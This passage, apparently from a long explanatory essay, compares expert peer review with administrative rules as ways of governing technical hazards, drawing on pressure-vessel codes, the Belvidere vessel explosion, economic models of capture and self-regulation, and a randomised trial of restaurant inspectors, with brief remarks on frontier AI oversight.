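# Expert peer review and administrative rules as ways of governing technical risk

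## What peer review and administrative rules are

Peer review and administrative rules are two ways of controlling a dangerous technology. An administrative rule is a requirement that a public authority writes in advance and officials check and enforce, such as a minimum thickness for the steel wall of a gas cylinder. In peer review, practitioners of the same field examine technical work, or an organisation's safety, and judge whether it is good enough. Governments and industries have used both on boilers, nuclear power stations, chemical plants, offshore rigs and genetic engineering. The choice between them now arises again for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them.

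The US Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives' text, governs how federal agencies work and defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect". "Future effect" matters most here because it means that people can read the rule before they act. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, adds that a regulation is a binding command, which excludes voluntary guidelines. The regulator is the public body that issues the command, monitors compliance and punishes breaches.

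In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined peer review as a documented, critical review by people who are at least as expert as the original work required, took no part in that work and, as far as practical, have no financial stake in it. The National Academies' *Definition of Peer Review* later adopted this definition. The reviewers judge whether the work is sound by examining its assumptions, calculations, methods and conclusions. The Commission used a separate term, "technical review", for checking work against requirements already set. An inspector enforcing administrative rules does a similar kind of checking, deciding whether work meets a requirement rather than whether it is sound.

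Sources disagree on whether colleagues inside an organisation can peer-review its work. The National Academies committee held that they cannot, and it told an office of the US Department of Energy to find another name for its in-house checks. In *Does peer review work?*, the legal scholar Daniel Ho uses the term for any direct and deliberative evaluation by peers in the discipline, including colleagues. His broader definition is more practical, as long as "outside reviewer" remains a separate term for someone who does not work for the organisation under review.

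### Four questions

The mechanisms differ in who judges, against what standard, with what access to information and with what consequence.

With an administrative rule, the authority makes most of the technical judgements once, when it writes the requirement. Inspectors then need to know the requirement and how to measure against it, but not how to design the plant. A peer reviewer's standard is what a competent practitioner with current knowledge of the field would accept. This standard changes as knowledge does, which helps with hazards that nobody had foreseen when the rules were written. But it is also vague, so two good reviewers can disagree and have no text to settle the matter.

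In practice, many rules also leave much to the inspector's judgment. Health codes, for instance, require "adequate spacing" between foods without specifying a distance. Ho cites a study of forty inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%. Courts have tried both peer review and rules to reduce similar inconsistency in sentencing. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to confer about sentences, and one of them, Theodore Levin, reported that the meetings affected the sentence in a third of cases. Sentencing guidelines were later introduced to achieve the same consistency through rules. Ho and Becky Elias (2016) recount this history and plainly prefer the judges' meetings.

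Regulators have stronger legal powers to obtain information than peer reviewers do. They can demand a permit application before work starts, inspect the site and call for records, but their inspectors mostly look for what the rules list. A peer reviewer can read the whole calculation and ask the designer to explain the numbers, but the organisation chooses what to show unless a law or contract gives the reviewer a right of access.

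Peer review and administrative rules differ most in their consequences. A regulator can respond to a bad finding with a sanction, such as a fine or a blocked release. A reviewer gives an opinion, which carries no penalty until someone else acts on it, for example when an insurer raises the premium, clients leave, or a regulator refuses a licence. Either overseer can also become too lenient. A regulator may be captured, meaning it comes to serve those it oversees instead of the public, and a reviewer may favour colleagues or paying clients.

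### One vessel, two examinations

Suppose a factory orders a steel cylinder, one metre across on the inside, to hold a liquid at 2 megapascals, about twenty times atmospheric pressure. An administrative rule requires a wall at least 10 millimetres thick. It also requires the maker to test the vessel by filling it with water at one and a half times the working pressure, or 3 megapascals, and limits the stress in the wall during the test to 150 megapascals. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. The maker has used 12 millimetres of steel, so the stress during the test is 3 × 500 ÷ 12, or 125 megapascals. The vessel holds, and an inspector measures the wall, reads the pressure gauge and signs the form. Any other inspector with the same instruments would have signed it too.

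Administrative rules can set numerical limits. For one type of steel gas cylinder more than six inches across, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a wall at least 0.090 inch thick and limits the calculated wall stress when the cylinder is at its test pressure. When a manufacturer asked how thick the wall of another type must be, the US regulator of hazardous cargo replied by letter that it must be at least 0.140 inch, and thick enough to keep the stress below a stated limit at twice the service pressure (PHMSA, 1998).

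A panel of engineers instead asks whether this design, in this use, can fail. One of them asks what the liquid is and learns that it is hot caustic soda, which can crack ordinary steel by stress corrosion, the growth of cracks in metal that is under tension and in contact with something corrosive. In daily use, the stress in the undamaged wall is 2 × 500 ÷ 12, or 83 megapascals. Where a long crack is six millimetres deep, only six millimetres of steel remain, and the average stress there doubles to 167 megapascals, more than the rule allowed even during the test. The stress is higher still at the tip of the crack. The water test on the first day could not have revealed a crack that took four years to grow, so the panel asks for heat treatment of the welds, a different steel, or a yearly inspection of the inside.

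The authority could add a clause on caustic liquids, and detailed codes contain many such clauses, but somebody has to know about the hazard first, and the list of possible liquids is very long. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which maintains the best-known code for boilers and pressure vessels, acknowledges in the foreword to its *Rules for Overpressure Protection* (2021) that the code's rules, with some exceptions, do not reflect deterioration from specific fluids. It adds that the code "cannot replace education, experience, and the use of engineering judgment". The foreword also forbids engineers to use their judgement to overrule a mandatory requirement, so they may demand more than the code does but not less.

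The panel also has weaknesses. If none of its members understands corrosion, they might not ask about the liquid. No country has enough engineers to convene a panel for every gas cylinder, whereas one inspector can measure dozens in a day.

### Who the outside reviewers are

A competitor of the organisation under review usually knows the most about current practice, because it faces the same problems with the same tools. But it also has the most awkward interests, since it may gain from delaying its rival or seeing the rival's secrets. If the rival will review it next year, it also has a reason to be lenient. The National Academies committee noted that it is often hard to find true experts without competing interests or personal relationships that at least look like a conflict.

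Independent specialists, such as consultants, academics and testing firms, have no rival product to protect. But they may lack a competitor's daily experience of the technology, and the organisation under review often chooses and pays them. Much of their work is auditing, which means checking an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard. This requires less judgement than a full peer review.

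An appointed panel is a group of experts chosen for one task. It can cover more fields than a single reviewer, and its members can correct one another. Its independence depends heavily on who appoints it and who receives its findings. A panel that reports to the regulator is in a different position from one that reports to the company's managers, even if both have the same members.

Expert peer review of technical risk differs from the refereeing of journal articles, which most people have in mind when they hear "peer review". *Is Peer Review Overrated?* describes referees as determining whether a journal or press publishes a work, a conference accepts it or a foundation funds it. They normally work from the manuscript alone, and if they pass a bad paper, other scholars can still refute it in print. A safety reviewer judges something that people will operate, may need to see the plant itself,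 and may have no chance to correct a mistake. Evidence about refereeing therefore applies only partly to safety review. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau finds the evidence consistent with referees being more reliable at filtering out weak submissions than at ranking strong ones. That is mildly encouraging, since safety review is a kind of filtering, but an otherwise excellent design can still contain a flaw that kills someone.

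### Forms in between

Rules vary in design, and some leave much of the judging to experts. The National Academies classify rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one cause of harm or the harm as a whole. The wall-thickness rule requires a means of addressing a single cause. Compliance with such rules is easy to check, but they address the danger that prompted them only indirectly and leave firms little room to use a better method.

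Other rules set a result and leave the method to the designer. A regulator may require that everyone can leave a building within a stated time, or that an electrical part pass a test for shock resistance. Firms can then innovate, but the regulator has to be able to measure the result, which can be costly or unreliable. The broadest rules set only the final outcome. US law, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A duty like this covers hazards nobody has listed, but the penalty tends to come after the accident, and firms may discount it because they expect no accident or because bankruptcy would limit what they pay. The National Academies doubt that such a duty is enough on its own where the harm could be catastrophic.

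A third design requires a safety plan. The firm must analyse its own hazards, choose controls, write them down, train its staff and revise the plan at intervals. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, drew on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that this approach can work well where firms differ greatly and their results are hard to monitor. It changes the regulator's job, because judging whether a plan is any good, rather than just confirming that it exists, requires an understanding of the plant and is close to peer review. The National Academies name the lack of such expertise in agencies as one of the design's main limits.

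A rule can also require peer review. The US Department of Energy runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees it. Under EPA's rule (the section headed *Peer review* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), the Department's application must document peer reviews of its conceptual models, its analyses of the waste and its evaluation of engineered barriers. The reviews must follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 procedure. The rule leaves the technical judgment to the reviewers. EPA's *Compliance Application Review Document (CARD) No. 27* (2010) describes their task as determining whether the technical work was done appropriately and suits its purpose.

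Under self-regulation, an industry or profession sets standards and enforces them on its own members, as American nuclear operators do when they review one another's plants. Self-regulation has a public backstop if a regulator can step in when the reviewers or their industry fail to act. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe a related arrangement for single firms, in which government directs them to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

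### Mixed systems

Almost no real system relies on peer review alone or administrative rules alone. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* found that in each of the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, regulators of pipelines and offshore oil used a mix of all the rule designs. The pressure vessel code also combines peer review and administrative rules. Committees of engineers write and revise it, and ASME reports that US states and localities and all the Canadian provinces have put it into law, which turns a professional standard into an administrative rule.

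A fatal accident in Belvidere, Illinois, shows how badly administrative rules and expert review can work together. NDK Crystal grew quartz there in steel vessels 50 feet tall, with walls 8.1 inches thick, that held a hot caustic solution at about 29,000 pounds per square inch. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *NDK Crystal Case Study* (2013), the steel of the first three vessels lacked the mechanical properties that the ASME code required, so the manufacturer could not certify them. NDK asked Illinois for special permission, and the state approved the vessels in 2003 after having an independent party review the design. One of them burst on 7 December 2009, and a flying steel beam killed a truck driver 650 feet away. The Board's investigators concluded that stress corrosion cracking was the likely cause.

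In this case, the state set aside an objection based on the written code after an expert review. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that because Illinois had also certified the vessels for noncorrosive service, the state required inspection only of the outside and the safety valves, while the cracks grew on the inside. An outside safety auditor warned that the vessels were cracking and should come out of service, but NDK ignored the warning, according to Safety+Health's *CSB issues report on fatal 2009 manufacturing explosion*. Many rules are written in response to accidents, and after this one the Board called for specific limits on material thickness in the ASME code, in a recommendation on its page *NDK Crystal Inc. Explosion with Offsite Fatality* (2013).

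### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well rules and reviews work, and each has limits. A theoretical model shows what inspectors and reviewers would do if its assumptions about their incentives held, but not whether they hold. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance, so they can attribute the resulting difference in outcomes to the treatment. Ho ranks trials above before-and-after comparisons for this reason, and he found that the earlier evidence on peer review in government consisted mainly of limited case studies. But trials need outcomes that occur often, such as violations on an inspection form, and catastrophes are rare. Boudreau adds that experiments on refereeing have established changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than any improvement in their judgement. A natural experiment, in which a new law applies to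 some firms but not others, can show the law's effects on a large scale and where the stakes are real, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. The long record of an industry shows whether a system lasts and how it handles bad findings over decades, but nobody can observe the same industry without that system. Accident investigations trace a failure through the people and documents involved, but because they start from failures, they don't count how often the same rule or reviewer prevented one.

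## Theory of what rules and reviewers detect and why reviewers go easy

### Deciding in advance or case by case

Someone has to work out what is safe, either before a firm acts or when an official later judges what it did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, bases an economic analysis of law on this difference in timing. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets most of its content when a court applies it to a particular driver. Rules usually take more work to create, because the authority must study the problem first. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every official who judges them, must repeat some of that study.

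Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose that a rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 to apply to each plant, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $20,000 to apply. The rule costs $1.9 million more at the start but saves $19,000 per plant, so it becomes cheaper after 100 plants. Gas cylinders easily exceed that number. A new type of reactor may never reach it, and if the technology changes after thirty plants, the authority has to pay for a second rule before savings from the first have covered its extra cost.

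Kaplow also argued that conduct is more likely to follow rules than standards when people can easily find out what the rules require. He distinguished this from the common complaint that rules are crude because they forbid some safe conduct and allow some dangerous conduct. Crudeness depends on how much detail the law takes into account, since an authority can write a very detailed rule and a court can apply a standard without considering much detail.

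Peer review resembles a standard because the panel studies each design afresh. But a court usually applies a standard after harm has occurred, whereas a panel can judge the design before the plant starts up, while the firm can still change the design.

### Firms that differ and harms that are hard to measure

A rule that requires a particular method suits an industry only if its firms work in similar ways and its technology is stable. A rule that requires a particular result is useful only if officials can measure that result. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the case for requiring safety plans is strongest where neither kind of rule fits.

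Inspections required by law can miss hazards. US law, for example, required meat inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set a limit at every point where they could control a hazard, and keep records. Officials may read the resulting plan and records and take samples, but the firm does not need their approval before it starts.

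The weakness of this approach is that firms generally know more than the government about how their operations cause harm, but have little reason to reveal what they know or to pay for fixes that mostly benefit others. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals trusted firms about as much as a law could. It required large users to write a plan for reducing toxic chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but it did not require them to carry out the plan, and the public could not see it. A reviewer from a similar plant has much of the same knowledge as the firm and can tell a serious plan from one written for show, but may not say so.

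### An example with known and novel hazards

Suppose inspectors enforcing written rules catch 90% of known hazards but only 10% of novel ones, which they find by luck or because an old rule happens to cover them. Suppose also that peer reviewers, who are less systematic, catch 70% of known hazards and 60% of novel ones.

If a fraction *n* of all hazards is novel, the inspectors catch 0.9 − 0.8*n* of the total and the reviewers catch 0.7 − 0.1*n*. The two are equal when 0.7*n* = 0.2, so the reviewers catch more once novel hazards exceed about 29% of the total. The share may well be lower in a mature industry and could be much higher in a new one.

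If reviewers suppress 30% of what they find, because they like the people they are reviewing, want to be hired again or expect the same treatment in return, they report only 49% of known hazards and 42% of novel ones. The break-even point then rises to about 56%, so leniency can reverse the choice between reviewers and inspectors in a wide range of cases. Leniency matters less when nearly all hazards are novel. If all of them were, reviewers would have to suppress five-sixths of their findings before they did as badly as the inspectors.

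| | Known hazards caught | Novel hazards caught | All hazards, if half are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Reviewers who report everything | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Reviewers who suppress 30% | 49% | 42% | 46% |
| Rules and reviewers who suppress 30% | 95% | 48% | 71% |

The last row assumes that inspectors and reviewers miss hazards independently, so a hazard the inspectors overlook is no harder than any other for the reviewers to find. Under this assumption, the two together miss about 5% of the known hazards (0.10 × 0.51) and about 52% of the novel ones (0.90 × 0.58).

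In practice, inspectors and reviewers will often miss the same hazards, because a well-hidden crack is hard for everyone to see. If their misses overlap as much as their detection rates allow, the reviewers add nothing on known hazards and the inspectors add nothing on novel ones. The combined detection rate is then 66%, compared with 76% if their misses overlap as little as possible. The range is fairly narrow because most of the gain from using both comes from their being good at different kinds of hazard.

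Dependence is more damaging when one overseer relaxes because of the other. If a panel took a passed inspection as a sign of safety and found only half as many novel hazards as before, the combined figure would fall to 62%. At Belvidere, the state's certification of the vessels had a similar effect on later inspections.

Written rules also limit the harm that lenient reviewers do. Where half the hazards are novel, suppression lowers the share of hazards caught by nearly 20 percentage points when reviewers work alone, but by only about 9 in the combined system, because inspectors still catch most of the known hazards that reviewers keep quiet about. The example leaves out false alarms and the cost of reviews. It also treats all hazards as equally serious, which favours rules if novel hazards tend to do more damage.

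### Turning findings into rules

These rates can change. "Democratic experimentalism", a school of thought about how public agencies should work, holds that peer review can improve both everyday practice and the rules themselves. As Ho describes it, the agency pools the review results, gives feedback to front-line staff and revises its programme. Two inspectors who judge the same kitchen differently have to give each other reasons, and they may find that one of them has misread the code, or that the code is unclear and needs rewriting.

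In the example, this turns novel hazards into known ones. Of 100 hazards, 50 are novel, and the lenient reviewers report 21 of those. If the authority writes a rule for each of the 21, inspectors using only the rules will catch 67% of all the hazards instead of 50%. Peer review would then be worth having even if the authority could afford it only once every few years.

But each addition makes the rulebook longer. By one count Ho cites, American nursing home inspectors enforced more than a thousand regulations, and a study of their work found that "some of the standards are completely forgotten". A section chief at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the same problem as "the alligator mouth and the hummingbird stomach". If the longer rulebook cut the share of known hazards that inspectors catch from 90% to 70%, their total would fall back to 53%, erasing nearly all the gain. An agency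 that learns from peer review therefore also has to delete and simplify rules.

### What a fix is worth, and to whom

Friendship and fees explain some suppression, but reviewers from the same industry also have a financial reason to demand less than the public would want. Suppose one of five similar firms in an industry can make a change that lowers its yearly risk of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that firm $1 billion, each of its four rivals $0.5 billion through lost customers and tighter controls, and the public $10 billion. The yearly value of the change is one percent of these losses, which is $10 million to the firm, $30 million to the industry as a whole and $130 million to everyone.

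Suppose the fix costs $15 million a year and the firm gets back $10 million from its own safer plant. The firm will not make the fix unprompted, because it would lose $5 million a year. Its peers will press for it, even if they must then make the same fix, because each firm would then pay $15 million and get back $30 million, with the extra $20 million coming from the other four firms' safer plants at $5 million each.

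If the fix costs $60 million, each firm would pay twice what it gets back, so reviewers acting for the industry will not press for it, even though its value to society is more than double its cost. The firm has its own reason to make any fix that costs less than $10 million, and its peers have a reason to demand fixes that cost between $10 million and $30 million. Between $30 million and $130 million, only someone acting for the public has a reason to insist.

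This calculation assumes the reviewers weigh the interests of the whole industry and will have to meet the same demands. But a single rival that expects no review in return gains $5 million a year from its competitor's fix and pays nothing, so it would recommend the $60 million fix, or even a wasteful one costing $200 million.

### Capture of the regulator

In principle, a regulator would impose the $60 million fix. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, gave the best-known reason to doubt that it would. He argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which buys it from politicians with campaign money, jobs and votes. The state can compel people to pay and to obey, and firms want to use that power to get subsidies or price controls, or to hinder their competitors.

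The argument depends on each firm having far more at stake than each member of the public. In the example, if all five firms had to make the $60 million fix, each would lose a net $30 million a year. The public would gain $500 million, which is $2 per person in a country of 250 million. A firm will hire lawyers and lobbyists to save $30 million a year, but hardly anyone will read a draft regulation to gain $2.

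Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states with shorter railway hauls set stricter limits on the weight of trucks, and took this as a sign that railways had used the law against a competitor. But thinly populated states tend to have longer hauls and fewer people whom a heavy truck might hit, so a legislature serving the public could have produced the same pattern. He described his results on occupational licensing as "not robust". His theory also failed to predict the environmental and consumer laws of the 1970s, which industry opposed, and the removal soon afterwards of controls on airlines and trucking, the regulations it explained best.

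A later version of capture theory, by the economist Sam Peltzman, is easier to defend. In it, the regulator seeks political support from every group with a stake and gives each something, so capture is a matter of degree. This implies that regulators are stricter just after an accident, when the public is paying attention, and more lenient after a few years without one.

Stigler thought it useless to preach to captured officials and advised changing what they are rewarded for. According to an anniversary essay in ProMarket, lawmakers, judges and lawyers have since tried to do something like this through transparency requirements, limits on private meetings between interest groups and officials, and close court review of agencies' reasons. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that a new rule that exempts existing businesses raises newcomers' relative costs. This form of capture deserves particular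 attention in safety regulation because the exempt plants are also the oldest.

### The threat of government oversight

Even an imperfect regulator can improve peer review, because the prospect of government action changes what the industry wants. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this for financial fraud. In the model, a customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. Only the agent sees how well the investment did, so a dishonest agent can report a good result as bad and keep the difference. To keep the agent honest, someone can investigate reports of bad results and punish liars, or the customer can promise the agent a large share of any good result, so that lying gains the agent little. The more investigation there is, the smaller this share can be.

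The agents belong to a self-regulatory organisation, which decides how often to investigate and cares only about its members' welfare. It chooses to investigate rarely, because customers must then offer larger success fees. The agents compete in everything else, but their joint control of enforcement gives them a near-monopoly.

The model then adds a government that cares about the customers. The government can also investigate, but at a higher cost because it has less access to information. It observes how strict the self-regulator is, then adds as much investigation as it thinks is missing. These extra investigations are expensive and drive away customers, which hurts the agents. The self-regulator therefore does better by investigating just enough that the government adds nothing. In equilibrium the government never investigates, but the threat that it would causes all of the self-regulator's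 extra strictness.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assign numbers to the model for a laboratory test. Without government oversight, their self-regulator would investigate 32% of reports of bad results and earn 17 points, while the government, whose score represents customers' welfare, would get 7. When the government can step in, a self-regulator that stays at 32% provokes extra investigations and ends up with 10 points. If it investigates 67% instead, the government stays out and gets 13 points, while the self-regulator gets 11, so being stricter leaves it slightly better off.

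The 168 participants in Prague played ten rounds each. By the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of the pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11% expected from random choice. Van Koten and Ortmann read this as confirmation, but it is moderate support at best, because many players in the self-regulator's role still failed to anticipate the government's reply, and the payoff table they saw already included the customers' behaviour.

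The model also depends on the government seeing how strict the self-regulator actually is before deciding what to do. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, removed that assumption, so the self-regulator could announce one policy and follow another. The government then can't trust the announcement, so it plans to do the investigating itself. Given that plan, the self-regulator does best by investigating nothing. With the same payoffs as before, the self-regulator gets 8 points instead of 11, and the government gets 6 instead of 13. In the baseline version of van Koten's experiment, 75% to 85% of pairs had settled on this outcome by the last rounds.

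Van Koten's remedy is light oversight of the self-regulator, just enough to verify that it does what it has announced. In safety review, this would mean that a regulator occasionally repeats a peer review, or reads the full reports, and compares the findings with what the industry body has said in public. The regulator would not have to inspect every plant.

Both versions concern brokers who cheat customers. Accidents differ from fraud in that the victims often have no dealings with the firm, but the same reasoning applies to the $60 million fix. Each firm saves $60 million by leaving it out and bears $30 million in expected losses, so it gains $30 million a year. If a regulator would discover the omission half the time, a penalty above $60 million removes that gain. If it would discover only one omission in ten, the penalty has to exceed $300 million, and a large enough penalty would bankrupt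 a firm before it paid.

Peer review can also weaken discipline by clients. In a later model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, 2007) found that a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties clients would otherwise impose on agents with poor records, and leave the clients worse off. A buyer who relies on an industry's seal of approval may stop checking the supplier's accident history.

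### Escalating sanctions

A regulator with a credible threat still has to decide when to use it. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue against relying consistently on either punishment or persuasion. A firm that wants to cheat will exploit an inspector who only persuades, and a firm willing to cooperate may stop if the inspector only issues fines. They recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator starts cooperatively, punishes a firm that does not cooperate and forgives it once it does.

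Ayres and Braithwaite picture the available sanctions as a pyramid, with mild ones at the bottom that the regulator uses most often and severe ones at the top that it uses rarely. The steps might be advice, a warning letter, a fine, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. They claim that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often the regulator will need it, because firms settle matters lower down. The regulator also needs the middle steps, because if its only sanction is to close the plant, nobody will expect it to do so over a missing weld record.

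One of their proposals, "enforced self-regulation", is between self-regulation and ordinary rules. Each firm writes its own safety rules, and a public authority approves them and enforces them if the firm does not. This resembles the safety plans that Coglianese and Lazer describe, with the enforcement that the Massachusetts law lacked.

Ayres and Braithwaite admit that friendly, repeated contact, which lets a regulator persuade firms, also makes capture and corruption easier. They propose giving citizens' associations a formal part in regulation, so that a third party watches both the regulator and the firms. On a page of his website titled *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite goes further and says that without third parties, money will capture and corrupt regulation.

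The strength of the top of the pyramid also varies with politics, as figures in their book show. In 1982, enforcement actions under the US Clean Water Act were at 27% of their 1977 peak. Two years later, after a public backlash, they were 30% above that peak. The federal workplace safety agency imposed no civil penalties over $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. An industry deciding in 1982 how honest to make its peer reviews would have had good reason to think that regulators would not step in.

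### Conditions for peer review

Six conditions for effective peer review follow from these models.

1. Shared losses. The rivals have to suffer from one another's accidents, as American reactor operators believe they would. In the example, if an accident cost each rival less than $125 million, the fix would be worth less than $15 million to the industry, and even the cheaper one would lose its supporters.

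2. Competent reviewers. The case for peer review rests on novel hazards, which take real expertise to find. Where half the hazards are novel, reviewers who report everything still have to catch 30% of the novel ones just to match the inspectors.

3. Reviewers whom the reviewed party does not choose. If one available reviewer suppresses 10% of findings and another suppresses 50%, a firm with a free choice has a reason to hire the second, so the average honesty of the profession gives little protection. American audit firms could choose their reviewers for decades, and critics called the results "clubby", as Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, recount.

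4. Full access. Reviewers cannot find a flaw in a document they never see. A firm that shows them two-thirds of its files will probably not pick the two-thirds at random.

5. Sanctions. The $15 million fix costs the firm $5 million a year more than the firm itself gains from it, so ignoring the reviewers must cost it more than $5 million. For the $60 million fix, the figure is $50 million. In frontier AI, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

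6. A public backstop. Peers have no reason to demand fixes that cost more than $30 million, however competent and honest they are. A regulator has to be able to demand these itself, or to make the industry expect that it will. It also has to be able to check how strict the reviews really are.

Weaknesses in several of these conditions multiply. For example, reviewers with full access might catch 60% of novel hazards. If the firm shows them only two-thirds of what they need, they catch about 40%. If they then suppress 30% of their findings, they report 28%, and if the firm acts on half of those reports, it fixes 14%. That is barely better than the 10% that inspectors catch by luck, although no single step looks disastrous. Strengthening one condition helps only in proportion to the others, so perfect access would raise the figure from 14% to just 21%.

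Some of the conditions also conflict. The most competent reviewers tend to work for competitors, to whom a firm is least willing to give full access. Heavy sanctions give a firm more reason to hide problems and a friendly reviewer more reason to leave them out of the report. Part of the solution may be to have reviewers report what they find and someone else decide the penalty, but the reviewers will still know what their report is likely to lead to.

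### Conditions for rules

Administrative rules depend on fewer conditions than peer review does, and those conditions concern knowledge more than motive. The hazards have to be known. In the example, rules do better than honest reviewers only when novel hazards make up less than 29% of the total, and better than lenient reviewers only when that share is below 56%.

Officials must also be able to measure compliance. Wall thickness and the temperature of a cold store are easy to measure, but microbes on a carcass used to be hard to measure, and the quality of a firm's management still is. When officials cannot measure what a rule requires, they tend to check something related that they can measure, such as whether the firm has a document with the right title.

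Rules work well only if technology changes slowly, partly because of Kaplow's point about cost. An authority that must keep rewriting a rule applies each version to only a few cases. Change also creates new hazards. If these start at 10% of all hazards and their share grows by ten percentage points a year while the rules stay the same, honest reviewers detect more than the inspectors within two years, and lenient reviewers do within five. Fast change also makes reviewing harder, because a review takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to publish how long they take to build a system alongside how long it takes to check it.

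Finally, there have to be enough inspectors, and they have to be capable. The example's 90% detection rate is generous, since the best rates among the nuclear inspectors in the study that Ho cites were somewhere above 60%. If inspectors caught 60% of known hazards and 10% of novel ones, they would do worse than honest reviewers whatever the mix of hazards, and worse than lenient reviewers once novel hazards made up more than about 26% of the total. Inspectors also have to be honest, as reviewers do. In 1988 and 1989, forty-six current and former staff of New York City's restaurant inspection service, which had about seventy inspectors at the time, pleaded guilty to extortion or were convicted of it.

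## Controlled experiments on reviewers, inspectors and auditors

### Restaurant inspectors in King County

Ho ran his trial of peer review with food inspectors at the Seattle and King County health department, the largest in Washington State. In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) surveyed research on how agencies manage front-line staff and found no other randomised trial of peer review inside a government agency.

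For 16 weeks, a randomly selected half of the inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants, each with a randomly chosen colleague. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, by the county's food safety manager (Elias, 2017), explains that pairs worked outside both inspectors' usual areas and took turns leading the visit. They scored each kitchen separately and then compared scores. The whole group met every week to discuss the parts of the health code that had caused the most disagreement. The other half of the staff carried on as before.

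The two inspectors in a pair disagreed 60% of the time when they observed identical conditions. In one restaurant, both saw Caesar dressing prepared with raw eggs but disagreed about whether this was a violation. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) adds that inspectors cited major code items differently even when they agreed about the risk to the food. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from how inspectors interpreted the code, and less from what they noticed in the kitchen.

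Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to find and score 17% to 19% more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed.

In the weekly discussions, the inspectors went over fine points of the rules and worked out together where the code left room for judgement. One exercise Elias presented concerns a rule that lets a kitchen keep food out of the refrigerator for up to four hours. The food must start at the right temperature, carry a discard time and be gone by that time, and the kitchen must have written procedures. If wraps are still on the table after their discard time, the inspector must mark a violation. If a restaurant using the method for the first time can't find its written procedures but everything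 else is in order, the inspector may pass it and ask for them by the next visit.

The trial therefore tested peer review as a way to enforce administrative rules better, not as a replacement for them. Colleagues from the same department checked how each other applied an existing list of known hazards. Some of what they learned went beyond the list. Three inspectors learned from Ray Solis, an inspector with 18 years' experience, to ask delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak at several venues.

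Ho did not measure illness. He also had no independent count of actual violations, so the 17% to 19% increase could include some undeserved citations. Most were probably deserved, because the county's inspectors had been missing many violations. Ho, Sherman and Wyman report in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* that county inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed such violations in 76% of their visits.

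It is harder to tell whether more citations lead to less illness. The county later introduced public restaurant ratings in phases so that researchers could compare areas with and without them. Independent contractors also observed food handling without reporting to the restaurants. After 18 months, Ho and Elias had found no appreciable effect of the ratings on food-borne illness, hospital admissions or risky practices. These results don't show whether peer review affected illness, because the ratings were a separate measure. But inspectors cited fewer critical violations once their findings affected a public rating, which supports the worry that reviewers become more lenient when a bad report has more serious consequences.

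The county kept peer review and extended it to all its inspectors, including the former control group. By Elias's figures, staff development rose from 145 to 189 hours a year per inspector, or from 7% to 9% of working time. This adds little time, but the programme is also much less intensive than the one Ho tested. Inspectors in the trial spent one day in five on peer inspections, whereas the permanent programme allows about twelve days a year. Because every inspector now takes part, the county has no control group for measuring how much of the effect remains with less peer review.

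### Scientists advising patent examiners

King County's reviewers and the people they reviewed knew the health code equally well. A trial at the US Patent and Trademark Office instead used outside reviewers who knew the science but not the procedure.

Patent examiners need help from experts. They have an average of 19 hours to study an application, search for earlier publications, and write rejections and replies. The job requires only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and most examiners have been in it for less than four years. They must grant the patent unless they find a legal reason to refuse, and the evidence for refusing may be in an obscure paper that a specialist would remember at once.

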